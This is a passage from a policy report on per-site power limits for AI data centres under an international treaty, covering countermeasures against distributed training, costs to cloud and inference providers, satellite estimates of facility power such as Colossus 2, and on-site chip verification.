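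MIRI's draft offers whistleblowers asylum, anonymity and protection from retaliation, but no financial rewards. According to its commentary, rewards would add an incentive, but a state might see them as paying its citizens to defect. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes whistleblower programmes as ready to use, but their effectiveness as unclear because it depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A per-site limit may increase the number who know, because it forces a cheating company to involve more staff. However, a cheating state can still deter reporting by choosing people it trusts and punishing the families of those who report.

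Short-notice inspections restrain both companies and states if inspectors know where to look. Under MIRI's draft, a country must give access to a suspected site within 24 hours, and inspectors may make up to 20 such visits a year in each country. Rahman cites a precedent of 18 a year between the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2022. Even one visit can produce evidence that exposes a whole network. But if the surviving sites can keep training, inspectors need to visit the suspected sites at the same time, and a network of a few dozen sites would use up the year's quota.

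The draft's more serious flaw is that its Executive Council has to approve each of these inspections by consensus. The council's first two members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the draft, both would still be expected to use their intelligence services, but a treaty meant to restrain states would be stronger without that veto.

### How the countermeasures compare

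Rahman finds that training spread across sites that are each below a monitoring threshold costs more than training in one place but can still exceed existing and proposed limits on training compute. The table gives Rahman's ratings of six countermeasures and the burden each would place on everyone else.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and other non-state actors | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
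|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
| Memory threshold for clusters | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Short-notice inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Caps on internet bandwidth | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

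The rating for bandwidth caps seems at odds with the recommendation because caps would work against companies if governments could impose them, but they would have to slow the public's connections far below today's speeds. Traffic monitoring fails because most traffic is encrypted and low-communication training adds little traffic. The memory threshold is the easiest of the four recommended measures to adopt, and MIRI's draft now includes one in its definition of a cluster.

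These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody has tried most of the measures on AI chips, but the order is plausible. The two recommended measures that rate "high" against companies depend on chips and people, and a developer needs more of both when it divides a run. No measure rates "high" against a state, so a treaty between rivals would have to combine several of them with ordinary intelligence work. Rahman also recommends tracking spending, since private purchases on this scale are hard to conceal in a market economy.

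None of the six measures deals with a company that openly complies with the per-site limit. To cover that case, negotiators would need to count all of a customer's sites together or limit the training run itself, and they could do either without new technology.

### What a limit does if it does not bind

Even without these additions, a per-site limit would impose some cost and delay. Training for the 10-gigawatt run described earlier would take about 5% longer at 100 megawatts per site and perhaps a third longer under *A Narrow Path*. Developers would also need a permit and a power supply for every site, which would give governments more time to notice a large project.

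The limit would also spread training over more landlords, power companies and possibly countries. Suppose a forbidden run uses 20 sites with different hosts, and each host has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting it. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one host does so is

**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%**

By the same arithmetic, a complete shutdown is less likely when there are more hosts. If each of 20 hosts has a 95% chance of obeying an order to stop, the probability that all of them obey is only 36%. This is one reason MIRI, in its draft, prefers fewer sites, which are easier to disable.

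Partial compliance would still slow a training run already under way. If 19 of the 20 sites closed, the last would need 20 times as long to finish the same run. A company that coordinates its own sites can also stop them all with one instruction, if it is willing. Kryś and colleagues are more concerned about networks whose participants coordinate among themselves, because a government would have no central operator to instruct. In 2025 they found that no training network was yet fully decentralised, though some developers were aiming for that.

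Copies of the model are a more lasting problem. When sites train by data parallelism, each one holds a complete copy. If all the training took place on one campus, closing it could leave no working copy, provided nobody had stored one elsewhere. With 20 sites in several countries, any host that refused to cooperate would keep the model from the last synchronisation and could run it on far fewer chips than training had needed.

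## What would a limit cost cloud and inference providers?

A per-site limit is meant to restrict large training runs, but it would also apply to companies that rent out chips or run finished models for users. Their costs would depend mainly on how low the limit is. A limit of 200 megawatts of IT power would probably raise the yearly cost of AI computing by 0.5% to 6%. The limit in *A Narrow Path*, about 8 megawatts with current chips, could raise it by 14% to 19%. Owners of part-built gigawatt campuses would lose much more.

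### Where size saves money

Epoch AI puts the capital cost of an AI data centre at $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion of this, and land, buildings and utility works for $12 billion. The total is about $30 billion per gigawatt of whole-facility power, the same as in Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports higher estimates of $35 billion from the broker Bernstein and $50–60 billion from Nvidia.

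A large cloud company buys servers for all its sites together, so the price per server hardly depends on how many it puts at one site. Any savings from building larger sites have to come from the other third of the capital cost and from running costs.

| Cost | Does it fall per megawatt as a site grows? |
|---|---|
| Servers and network equipment | Hardly |
| Land | Little, and it is a small part of the total |
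| Substations | Somewhat, because buildings can share lines and spare transformers |
| Cooling plant and backup generators | Hardly, because operators add more units of the same size |
| Staff and security | Yes, but mostly among small sites |
| Permits and power contracts | Yes, though very large loads are harder to contract |

Almost all the measured savings from larger sites are at the lower end of the scale. Rogers (2026), in *How scale and occupancy shape data center and colo economics*, cites average American construction costs from Cushman & Wakefield's 2025 guide: $13 million per megawatt for sites of 1 to 5 megawatts, $11.7 million for 5 to 20, and $10.3 million above 20. The top band includes both 25-megawatt sites and gigawatt campuses, so these figures cannot show whether the cost per megawatt keeps falling as sites grow within it.

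An older study by the Ponemon Institute found a much steeper fall. According to Data Center Knowledge, the yearly cost per kilowatt was $26,495 at sites of 500 to 5,000 square feet and $5,467 at those above 50,000. But 50,000 square feet is only about an eighth of one building at Microsoft's Wisconsin campus. (A maker of data-centre power equipment paid for the study.)

KPMG's *Benchmarking CapEx and OpEx in the Global Data Centre Market* (2026) explains why running costs flatten. Sites need staff on duty day and night, and filling one post all year takes four people. One interviewee said that the same team can run 30 megawatts or 80, but that 100 is "a different ballgame". The number of guards depends on the number of entrances, and the amount of maintenance depends on the number of chillers and generators. A campus does save some money by sharing gatehouses, patrols and control rooms. KPMG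 studied ordinary cloud sites, but AI sites may need more specialised staff.

Large campuses also miss some of the savings their size would allow. McKinsey's *Scaling bigger, faster, cheaper data centers with smarter designs* finds that most developers repeat the same building several times and give each one its own backup systems. A one-gigawatt campus built this way could need up to 290 diesel generators. Putting the buildings in different counties adds less cost if they already work independently than if they share systems. McKinsey thinks better designs could cut capital spending by 10% to 20%, partly by sharing backup across a campus, so a limit might cost more in future than it would now.

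Epoch AI estimates that a 1-gigawatt facility costs $8.5 million per megawatt a year to own and run. An earlier version of the same model gave $10.8 million per megawatt for a 100-megawatt facility. The 21% difference is not strong evidence that larger sites are cheaper, because the new version also replaced H100 servers with Blackwell racks and updated other prices.

### What inference loses when an operator divides it

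A Blackwell rack has about 13.8 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model with plenty of room for users' conversations. A 200-megawatt site has space for about 1,600 racks, each able to run its own copy of the model. Even a site at the limit in *A Narrow Path* could have about 60 racks. Li and colleagues report that over 98% of language-model jobs need fewer than 100 chips, although these small jobs probably account for a much smaller share of total computing.

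Dividing the racks among sites could waste spare capacity. Suppose demand at each of five sites varies independently, with a standard deviation of 10%, and the operator keeps two standard deviations in reserve. Each site then needs 20% more capacity than its average demand. If the sites can share their load, the reserve shrinks to

**20% ÷ √5 ≈ 9%**

If its sites could not share requests, the operator would need about 10% more capacity (1.20 ÷ 1.09) to serve the same users. On a gigawatt, that would cost almost $4 billion. But under a per-site limit, an operator could still send each request to whichever site is free, since text needs very little bandwidth and crosses a continent in milliseconds. Pooling is also less valuable than the formula suggests, because demand rises and falls at the same times of day in many places.

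*Cloud Computing and Electricity* (2020) describes a similar saving in labour. One administrator could look after more than 1,000 servers in a very large data centre, but only about 140 in a medium-sized one. Administrators can now manage servers remotely with the same software, so this saving probably depends more on the size of the company than on the size of each site.

Storing a model at several sites adds little expense, since five copies of a one-terabyte file cost almost nothing. Customers' data is harder to split between sites, because an operator has to either copy it to every site or send each customer to the site that holds their data.

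Delay matters for only a few services, such as driverless cars and video games generated by AI. For these, several scattered sites can be better than one, because more users are close to a site.

For a developer, the most important loss would be flexibility. A developer with a large campus can use thousands of racks for a training run one week and for serving users the next. Under a limit, it could still switch each site between the two uses, but a training run that needed more than one site would depend on the long-distance links described earlier. Companies that only serve models would not have this problem.

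How much a developer would lose therefore depends on how it divides its computing between training, research and inference. The contracts that would show this are often secret. Across the industry, inference could overtake training in 2027, according to JLL's *2026 Global Data Center Outlook* (2026). If it does, a ceiling would hardly affect the larger part of the industry.

### One campus or five sites

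Consider a cloud company that wants 1 gigawatt of IT power for inference and can build either one campus or five sites of 200 megawatts. Epoch AI converts capital into yearly costs by charging 24% of the price of servers and 13% of the price of buildings each year, which covers both replacement and the cost of money. Its assumptions also give the electricity bill, at 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, 71% average use and 14% extra for cooling and other overheads:

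**1,000 MW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × $83.40 per MWh ≈ $591 million**

CRE Daily's *Data Center Construction Costs Jump 21% Since 2024* reports the shares of construction cost from Cushman & Wakefield's 2026 guide: 21% for power infrastructure, 17% for buildings and site work, 16% for contingency and 7% for land. The remaining 39% includes cooling. The table applies these shares to Epoch AI's $12 billion figure and, for simplicity, treats land the same way as buildings. The percentages in the last column are assumptions, and so are the extra costs calculated from them.

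| Yearly cost, $ million | One campus | Five sites, low case | Five sites, high case | Assumed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and network | 6,240 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Power infrastructure | 328 | +16 | +66 | 5% to 20% |
| Buildings and site work | 265 | 0 | +27 | 0 to 10% |
| Land | 109 | −16 | +11 | −15% to 10% |
| Contingency | 250 | 0 | +25 | 0 to 10% |
| Cooling and other construction | 608 | 0 | +61 | 0 to 10% |
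| Electricity | 591 | 0 | +30 | 0 to 5% |
| Extra fixed staff, security and maintenance | – | +42 | +85 | See below |
| Extra spare capacity | – | 0 | +168 | 0 to 2% |
| **Total** | **8,391** | **+42** | **+473** | **0.5% to 5.6%** |

The staff line uses KPMG's figure of $10.6 million a year for running a 30-megawatt site in the UK, excluding electricity. If the minimum team can handle 30 to 80 megawatts, this figure is a reasonable estimate of the fixed cost of each of the four additional sites. The high case doubles it because AI sites are more complex.

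The high case for construction adds about $1.5 billion in capital. This can be checked against Rogers's figures, in which the cost per megawatt is 14% higher in the 5–20 megawatt band than in the band above it. If reducing facility size from one gigawatt to 200 megawatts raised construction costs by the same 14%, the increase would be $1.6 billion. The table leaves out fibre for joint training, which would cost roughly another $500 million on the earlier estimates but is not needed for inference.

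The result changes under the stricter ceiling in *A Narrow Path*, where the same gigawatt would need about 130 sites. If construction cost 14% more per megawatt and each extra site cost $7.1 million to $10.6 million a year to run (KPMG's figures for Spain and the UK), the total would rise by 14% to 19%. This estimate is probably too high, because one company could run many small sites remotely. Still, fixed costs, which barely matter for a 200-megawatt site, become the largest item for an 8-megawatt one.

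### Can smaller sites be cheaper or faster?

Li and colleagues found that ten clusters of 1,000 chips need 40% fewer switches than one cluster of 10,000. Two layers of 128-port switches can join at most 128² ÷ 2 = 8,192 chips at full speed, so the larger cluster needs a third layer. A 200-megawatt site has about 114,000 GPUs and would also need a third layer to join them all at full speed. An inference company could get the same saving on a large campus by leaving its groups of racks unconnected, so the saving doesn't depend on building small sites.

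The stronger argument is about speed. In *The Compute Coalition*, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries. In the United States, a one-year delay would reduce the facility's lifetime value by $543 million, or more than 5%. Doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million. Each month of delay postpones nearly $200 million in revenue.

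The extra costs of division look modest beside these figures. At a 9% discount rate, $473 million a year for 12 years has a present value of about $3.4 billion. A six-month delay to a gigawatt of capacity costs about as much, based on estimates by Phillips-Robins and colleagues. In the low case, dividing the campus would pay for itself if it brought the capacity into use about two weeks sooner.

Whether splitting a large facility into smaller sites would shorten the wait for a grid connection depends on the utility. Epoch AI reports a 55-month wait for American grid requests above 200 megawatts. That wait would still apply to a site with 200 megawatts of IT power, which draws at least 240 with cooling. Energy Connects' *Data Centers Face Seven-Year Wait for Dominion Power Hookups* reported in 2024 that the main utility in northern Virginia expected waits of up to seven years for data centres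 above 100 megawatts. A company there would have to divide a gigawatt among more than ten sites to avoid the longer wait. If every developer did that, the queue for smaller connections would also grow.

Federal rules may reduce the difference. CSIS's *Large Load Reform* explains that the US government has asked its energy regulator to speed up connections for all loads above 20 megawatts. Some large campuses are also built quickly. In Epoch AI's 2025 data, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from 1 to 3.6 years, and a company that can build that fast on one campus gains nothing by dividing it.

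### Who would lose and who would gain

New sites could adapt to a ceiling at the design stage, but existing ones could not. The five largest AI sites have a combined IT power of 4,419 megawatts, according to Epoch AI. A ceiling of 200 megawatts per site would put 3,419 of those megawatts over the limit. At $12 million per megawatt, the buildings and power equipment for that excess cost about $41 billion. The servers cost another $89 billion, but their owners could move them.

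Moving the chips would take time, because the replacement buildings would need sites, permits and power. If the idle chips could have earned as much as new Blackwell servers, their owners would lose $6.8 billion in revenue a month. If a limit took effect immediately, the owners could therefore lose more revenue within a year than the buildings are worth.

A limit would affect part-built campuses differently, since chips usually arrive last. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* describes a projected 1,000-megawatt site costing $37.9 billion, none of which was operating in mid-2026. If the owners finished the buildings and were then limited to 200 megawatts, they could not use about $9.6 billion of construction for AI. They could redirect the surplus chips before delivery, and perhaps rent the empty halls to ordinary cloud customers if the treaty counted only AI chips.

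Lenders' losses would depend on who guarantees the debt. The anonymous research wiki *AI Capex & Datacenters* describes a $27.3 billion financing for Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana. Meta's initial lease lasts only four years, but Meta guarantees the site's value for 16 years, so it might bear much of the loss. Other projects have weaker backing. CBRE's *Midyear Outlook* (2026) notes that some landlords lease large amounts of capacity to tenants without an investment-grade credit rating. If a limit made part of a campus unusable, those landlords and their banks would be the most exposed to losses.

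Host towns can depend heavily on the tax revenue. In Loudoun County, Virginia, data centres provide 38% of the county's general fund. They bring relatively few permanent jobs. In a proposal for 5-gigawatt sites, OpenAI assumed 80 employees per 100 megawatts, according to DatacenterDynamics' *Here's the 5GW, 30 million sq ft data center pitch doc*. At that rate, a town that expected a gigawatt campus and got 200 megawatts would have 160 jobs instead of 800. Four other towns would get the rest, so for the country as a whole this is mostly a transfer between towns.

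Owners of medium-sized sites that already have power would benefit most clearly. JLL puts worldwide data centre occupancy at 97%, so these landlords could probably raise rents. Smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI might gain too. Analysys Mason's *Building AI data centres at half the cost* (2026) reports that they are building on old industrial land, near underused power plants and at former cryptocurrency mines with grid connections. Many such places would be too small for a gigawatt campus but large enough for a site under the limit.

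### Where investment went after local restrictions

Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019 and resumed accepting applications only gradually from 2022. Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, has since become one of the world's main data centre locations. Cushman & Wakefield's *Dallas, Texas Ranked No. 1 Primary Data Market in the World* ranks it fifth among primary markets in 2026, and Epoch AI lists two large AI sites there. Johor also has much more land than Singapore, so the pause was probably not the only reason for its growth.

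Opponents and officials in the United States blocked or delayed $130 billion of projects in early 2026, roughly as much as in all of 2025, according to Korolov. Developers are still planning more construction, often in new places. Cushman & Wakefield counts $91 billion of work under way in "frontier" markets outside the established centres and $631 billion in planned and precommitted projects. CRE Daily attributes the shift to cheap land and available power, so local bans may have contributed only a little.

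Both cases suggest that investment moves elsewhere when one place blocks it. Similarly, in the financial model in *The Compute Coalition*, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the most attractive of ten countries, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. If only one country adopted a strict ceiling, it could lose projects even if the ceiling added little to construction costs. Under an international limit, companies could avoid the ceiling only by moving to countries outside the agreement, and those that stayed could still build smaller sites.

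### Exemptions for existing and inference-only sites

Exempting existing sites would avoid most of the stranded investment, but only the companies that already have the facilities best suited to large training runs would have access to them. At a ceiling of 200 megawatts, at least 17 sites would be exempt, and newcomers could not build anything comparable. If the exemption also covered sites under construction, developers would have a strong reason to start building before the treaty took effect.

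A power-based exemption would allow more computing as chips became more efficient. Negotiators could prevent this by freezing each exempt site at its current total processing performance. The owner could then replace old chips but not add computing capacity. After five years of 40% annual efficiency gains, a gigawatt campus would need only about 190 megawatts for the same performance, so its power use would fall towards the ceiling without anyone having to remove working servers.

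The cost of a limit depends more on whether owners can use their servers for a normal lifespan than on whether those servers are on one site or five. Epoch AI calculates that a gigawatt facility would cost about $13 billion a year if its computing equipment lasted only three years, compared with $8.5 billion in its main estimate. A transition period of several years would therefore save owners far more than a slightly higher limit. But owners could keep training models at the largest sites during that period, so the site limit alone would not be enough for a treaty meant to prevent dangerous training soon.

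An exemption for inference-only sites is harder to justify. Inspectors would have to check what the chips were doing, and a site limit is supposed to make that check unnecessary. The exemption would also save companies little, because inference is the work they can split across sites most cheaply.

An exemption for inference makes more sense under a very low ceiling, where dividing inference among smaller sites could add 14% or more to its cost. A treaty could then allow a large inference campus if its racks were split into small groups connected only by slow links, as in the pod design described earlier. The operator would keep the shared substation, staff and security, and would lose only the fast connections that inference hardly uses. But the campus could still produce training material for another site, so the exemption would also have to limit that.

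## Can the size of a known facility be checked from outside?

A treaty that capped a site's electricity, or froze an exempt site at its present computing rate, would need a way to measure both. Inspectors can estimate a known facility's power capacity from satellite images, which show its buildings and usually its cooling equipment. The number of chips is harder to estimate because it depends on which model the operator has installed. Inspectors cannot tell from outside the building how the chips are connected or what they are computing.

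### From cooling equipment to chips

Epoch AI has published the most detailed method for such estimates. The first step is to locate the site, which is trivial if the owner has declared it. Otherwise, analysts look for cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. For example, after news reports placed some Amazon data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch AI found them by searching images of the county for cleared land and buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

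The next step is to read the permits. American data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the application gives the generators' number and capacity. It may also include blueprints. Backup capacity often matches a site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly have much less, so an estimate based on the permit can be too low. Companies also change their plans after filing, and some local governments don't put permits online.

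Analysts then identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and their fans, which requires images with pixels of 30 centimetres or less. Mistakes at this step can be large. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at Fairwater Wisconsin for evaporative cooling towers and calculated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Cooling equipment can also be hard to see from outside. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

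The count gives an estimate of power:

**IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power equipment. Epoch AI uses a statistical model based on hundreds of products to predict each cooling unit's capacity from features such as the number and diameter of its fans. In theory, the true capacity could be twice or half the prediction, but the estimates have so far been between 77% and 118% of the available reference values, though Epoch AI tuned the model partly on those values. That range is narrower than the margin given earlier, which was a factor of 1.4 for four estimates in five.

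The last step converts power into chips:

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × 1.74)**

As before, the factor of 1.74 covers the rest of the server and the network. If the company has not disclosed which chips a site uses, Epoch AI infers the chip model from estimates of what each company owns, assuming that chips enter service about three months after they are sold. For instance, it assumes that a Microsoft site that opened by mid-2025 uses Nvidia's B200.

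### A worked example: Colossus 2

By September 2025, SpaceXAI had installed 121 air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2. Epoch AI estimated that they could support 200 megawatts, or about 1.65 megawatts each. Nvidia rates its Blackwell GPUs at 1,000 to 1,200 watts, depending on the version, so the site had room for

**200,000,000 W ÷ (1,000 to 1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 96,000 to 115,000 GPUs**

SemiAnalysis counted 119 chillers at xAI's Colossus 2 in late August and estimated the site's capacity at roughly 200 megawatts, enough for about 110,000 GPUs (*xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter*).

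SpaceX later disclosed the actual figures in its S-1, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. The first cluster had about 110,000 GPUs and 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI believes this covers only the servers, and adds 14% for other computing equipment to get 239 megawatts. The estimate from the chillers was 16% too low if Epoch AI is right, or 5% too low if SpaceX meant all the computing equipment.

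The estimated chip count was close because analysts knew which chips to expect. If they had assumed H100s, they would have estimated 164,000 H100-equivalents from the same 200 megawatts, when the actual figure was about 278,000.

In January 2026 the site's owner, Elon Musk, announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's satellite image showed only about 350 megawatts of cooling, as Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reported. Epoch AI now thinks that only 239 megawatts of computing equipment was running at the time, because some of the cooling was for the next cluster, whose chips were not yet in use.

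Epoch AI's estimate of 946 megawatts for June 2026 is based on the expansion described in the S-1. The cooling equipment could support about 850 megawatts and the power supply about 900, which convinced Epoch AI that the expansion had happened. An analyst with only the images would have estimated about 10% less.

### How other estimates compared

| Site | Estimate from outside | Disclosed or reference figure |
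|---|---|---|
| Google Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW of cooling | 212 MW, from the water flow in a permit |
| Colossus 2, first cluster | 200 MW, 110,000 GPUs | 210 MW of "compute power", 110,000 GPUs |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW, 230,000 GPUs | More than 300 MW, over 220,000 GPUs |
| Colossus 1, third substation | 150 MW | 150 MW, from the local utility |

The Omaha building has seven cooling towers with two large fans each. The permit lists a flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which works out to 212 megawatts using standard conversions.

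The Colossus 1 comparison is not a fully independent check. Anthropic published the disclosed figures in May 2026, when it rented the whole site. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists Musk's own breakdown of the GPUs among its sources, so the two figures agree partly because both come from the company. The Federation of American Scientists estimates the site at 200 to 500 megawatts from the cooling equipment alone.

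Epoch AI had six sources for the power of each building at Stargate Abilene, including cooling. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147 megawatts.

These results suggest that outsiders can measure the power of a large American site reasonably well. But the sample is small, and the companies had to file permits and inform investors. Estimates would probably be worse in a country that didn't publish permits, or for an operator that wanted to mislead inspectors.

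### What other signals add

An electricity meter measures how much power a site uses, which photographs cannot show. But Epoch AI estimates that average consumption is only 60% to 80% of capacity, so a site that averages 140 megawatts could have a capacity of 175 to 233 megawatts. The highest reading over a year would be a better guide to capacity. Utility meters also miss electricity that the operator generates itself. And inspectors have to trust the utility's readings, though the utility may belong to the state they are checking.

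Substations and transmission lines indicate how much power a site could take from the grid. At Colossus 1, two substations of about the same size stood on opposite sides of the building. The Memphis utility had said that one had a capacity of 150 megawatts, so analysts could infer a similar figure for the other, and the utility's later statements supported this. But a finished substation may not yet supply power. The second substation looked complete in September 2025 but did not appear to be connected to the building. Substations may also be indoors in hot countries such as the United Arab Emirates, and often are in China, and cables can run underground.

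Gas turbines can be recognised from the air by their exhaust stacks and air filters. Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed 35 turbines in April 2025, although xAI had been offered permits for only 15. By October the company had reduced the number to 12. Cleanview, which tracks energy projects, estimates that these 12 supply 198 megawatts, for a total of about 500 with the grid connection. Dividing the total by 1.4 to allow for cooling and other overheads gives a computing load of 356 megawatts, close to the estimate of 340. Without that adjustment, the figure would be almost half too high. Turbine counts can mislead when some units are spares, or when the power plant is off the site, as at Colossus 2.

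Epoch AI uses thermal infrared images from drones to help establish when a site has started operating and what kind of cooling it has. The images show that equipment is running when the drone passes, but not the site's full capacity or whether the heat comes from AI chips. Drones also need permission to fly nearby, which a hostile government would refuse.

A facility's construction is easier to follow from outside than its operation. The Emirati company Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. Images taken before the roof goes on may show how many rows of racks the building will hold. After a site opens, little changes outside except the vehicles in the car park.

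Construction pace is a poor guide to opening dates. In November 2025, Epoch AI forecast that five sites would pass one gigawatt of whole-facility power by July 2026. According to its current figures, New Carlisle was roughly on time. Colossus 2, forecast for February, passed that level between April and June, and Abilene, forecast for July, had passed it by November. Meta Prometheus and Fairwater Atlanta still appear to be below it. A treaty body could use images to see that a large site was being built, but it would need a visit or a meter to know when the site had crossed a limit.

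### What each kind of limit leaves visible

| Limit on | What outsiders can establish | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|
| Floor area | Measured directly from images | Number of storeys; space not used for AI |
| Installed cooling | Counted at most AI sites | Indoor equipment; spare units |
| Power capacity | Estimated, usually within a factor of 1.4 | Wrong type of cooling; unfinished equipment |
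| Electricity used | Known only with meter readings | On-site generation; untrustworthy records |
| Number of chips | Estimated if the model is known | Wrong model |
| Computing rate or memory | Estimated if the model is known | Wrong model |
| Bandwidth between chips | Nothing | – |
| Training or inference | Nothing | – |

The error in power estimates matters most near a limit. Suppose a treaty allows 200 megawatts of IT power and estimates are equally likely to be too high or too low. With Epoch AI's margin of error, inspectors could be about 90% confident of a violation only if their estimate was 280 megawatts or more, and about 90% confident of compliance only if it was 143 or less. An estimate between those figures would call for a visit or documents from the operator. A limit on computing rate would have a wider range of inconclusive estimates, because uncertainty about the chips adds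 to uncertainty about the power.

Negotiators could allow for this by setting the threshold for inspections well below the ceiling. If every site estimated to use more than 140 megawatts had to admit inspectors, few sites that actually use more than 200 would go uninspected. But a country with many mid-sized sites would have to accept many inspections of sites that comply.

### New chips in the same building

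Satellite images and electricity meters can both miss the replacement of old chips with faster ones. Colossus 1 has a mix of older and newer Nvidia chips, equivalent to 276,000 H100s, on 340 megawatts. If SpaceXAI refitted it with chips as efficient as those at Colossus 2, the same power would support about 400,000 H100-equivalents, 46% more, and the building, substations and cooling towers could all stay the same.

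Epoch AI's method infers which chips a building contains from the date it opens. This works for new buildings, but the method has particular trouble detecting later chip replacements. Analysts would have to learn of a replacement from sales figures, company statements or people who work there. In countries where such information is secret, the estimate could stay out of date for years.

An estimate of a facility's power can also change when the number of chips apparently hasn't. During 2025 and early 2026, SpaceXAI replaced the air-cooled chillers at Colossus 1 with cooling towers. Epoch AI's estimate of the facility's power fell from 340 megawatts to 268 in September and returned to 340 in November, with no evidence that the company had removed any chips.

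To enforce a limit on computing rate, inspectors would therefore need access to the building.

### What inspectors could check on site

Operators would first declare how many chips of each model they have and where. Mauricio Baker and colleagues, in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider declarations of ownership much less sensitive than declarations of use, which would include the AI models themselves. A list of sites could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union accepted a similar risk when they told each other where their nuclear bases were.

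Inspectors would then visit and compare the declaration with the hardware. Scher and Thiergart think visits to count chips and install cameras could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Inspectors could recognise a particular chip later by a secret digital key built into it, which the H100 has, or by a low-tech seal. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Ben Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter, which forms a random pattern that inspectors can photograph and compare on the next visit.

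Harack and colleagues see scale as the main remaining difficulty, because inspectors could not keep rechecking the world's millions of AI chips. They propose full inspections only at the start of an agreement, followed by checks of samples, repaired equipment and suspicious sites.

Samples can be quite small. A 200-megawatt site has about 1,600 racks. Suppose the operator has secretly put newer chips in 16 of them, and inspectors open 160 at random. The chance that they find at least one is

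**1 − (chance of missing all 16) ≈ 1 − 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 81%**

Inspecting sixteen racks, only 1% of the site, would almost certainly catch an operator who had refitted a tenth of it. This assumes that inspectors can choose any rack and that the operator cannot move chips during the visit.

Between inspectors' visits, cameras would record whether anyone brought in or removed equipment. Data centres already use security cameras, though a treaty would need ones that reveal tampering. Inspectors could also visit during construction to check for hidden rooms, a practice borrowed from nuclear inspections. Baker and colleagues classify both measures as supplementary, because neither could verify compliance on its own.

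Inspectors can also trace cables, which would show them much about the interconnect that outsiders cannot learn. Proving that no other connection exists is harder. Harack and colleagues point out that communications equipment keeps getting smaller and easier to hide, so a strict bandwidth limit would need continuous monitoring as well as visits.

### Power sensors and network taps

An exemption for inference-only sites would also require evidence of what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues describe two kinds of device that could provide it without changes to the chips.

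Power sensors would record how much electricity the chips use. Inspectors would compare the readings with the operator's declared work to look for undeclared computing. They would need to know how efficiently the declared work could have run, and determining this remains an unsolved problem. Keeping measurement errors small might require a sensor on every chip. Colossus 2 would need about 580,000 sensors, or about 8,100 if one per rack were accurate enough.

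Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that passes between servers or chips, and a trusted computer would check whether the sample fits the declared work. Taps on the links between individual chips would be the most informative, but manufacturers would have to redesign some of their most advanced hardware to accommodate them. Taps are useless on encrypted traffic unless the operator shares the key.

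### Secrecy and readiness

Governments object that inspections reveal more than they are meant to. This risk seems manageable for visits. Harack and colleagues note that an inspector walking through a data centre can see the layout, hardware and cables they came to check, but not a model or its training data. American and Soviet inspectors worked at missile sites, which were much more sensitive. The objection is stronger where AI chips share a building with military equipment, so Harack and colleagues advise governments to keep them apart. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* adds that even a site's location or capacity can reveal strategic information.

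Taps and sensors raise a more serious concern, because someone could build them to spy on a data centre or sabotage it. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides agree on simple, open designs, take apart a random sample of devices to check them, and strictly limit what data can leave the site. Harack and colleagues propose sending sensitive checks to a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together, where neither could read the other's data, but nobody has yet built one for this purpose.

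| Measure | What it would establish | Estimated readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Inventories, visits and cameras | Number and model of chips; visible cables | Immediately, if governments grant access |
| Power sensors | Whether the chips do more work than declared | Months to a few years; analysis unsolved |
| Network taps | Whether the traffic fits the declared work | Months to a few years; the strongest versions take longer |
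| New monitoring features in chips | What each chip computes | Several years, plus time to replace older chips |

Harack and colleagues think governments could design and install external devices within months with a focused effort, though they expect a complete system to take a few years. The estimate of months is optimistic, given the unsolved problems that Baker and colleagues list. The UN board found even less agreement about monitoring hardware that rival states could trust. Experts' views ranged from thinking it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it was impossible.

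A ceiling on chips or computing rate depends much less on these devices, since inspectors can check it with lists, visits and cameras. It depends most on each government agreeing to let foreign inspectors in.

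## Could a small hidden cluster be found, and what could it do?

Inspectors can count chips only at sites that governments know about. A per-site limit can therefore manage the risk from hidden clusters only if verifiers can find every undeclared site large enough to produce a dangerous model. On present evidence, the smallest undeclared site that verifiers can expect to find and the smallest site that could produce a dangerous model may both be near 10,000 H100-equivalents, but either estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

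### The smallest site a verifier can find

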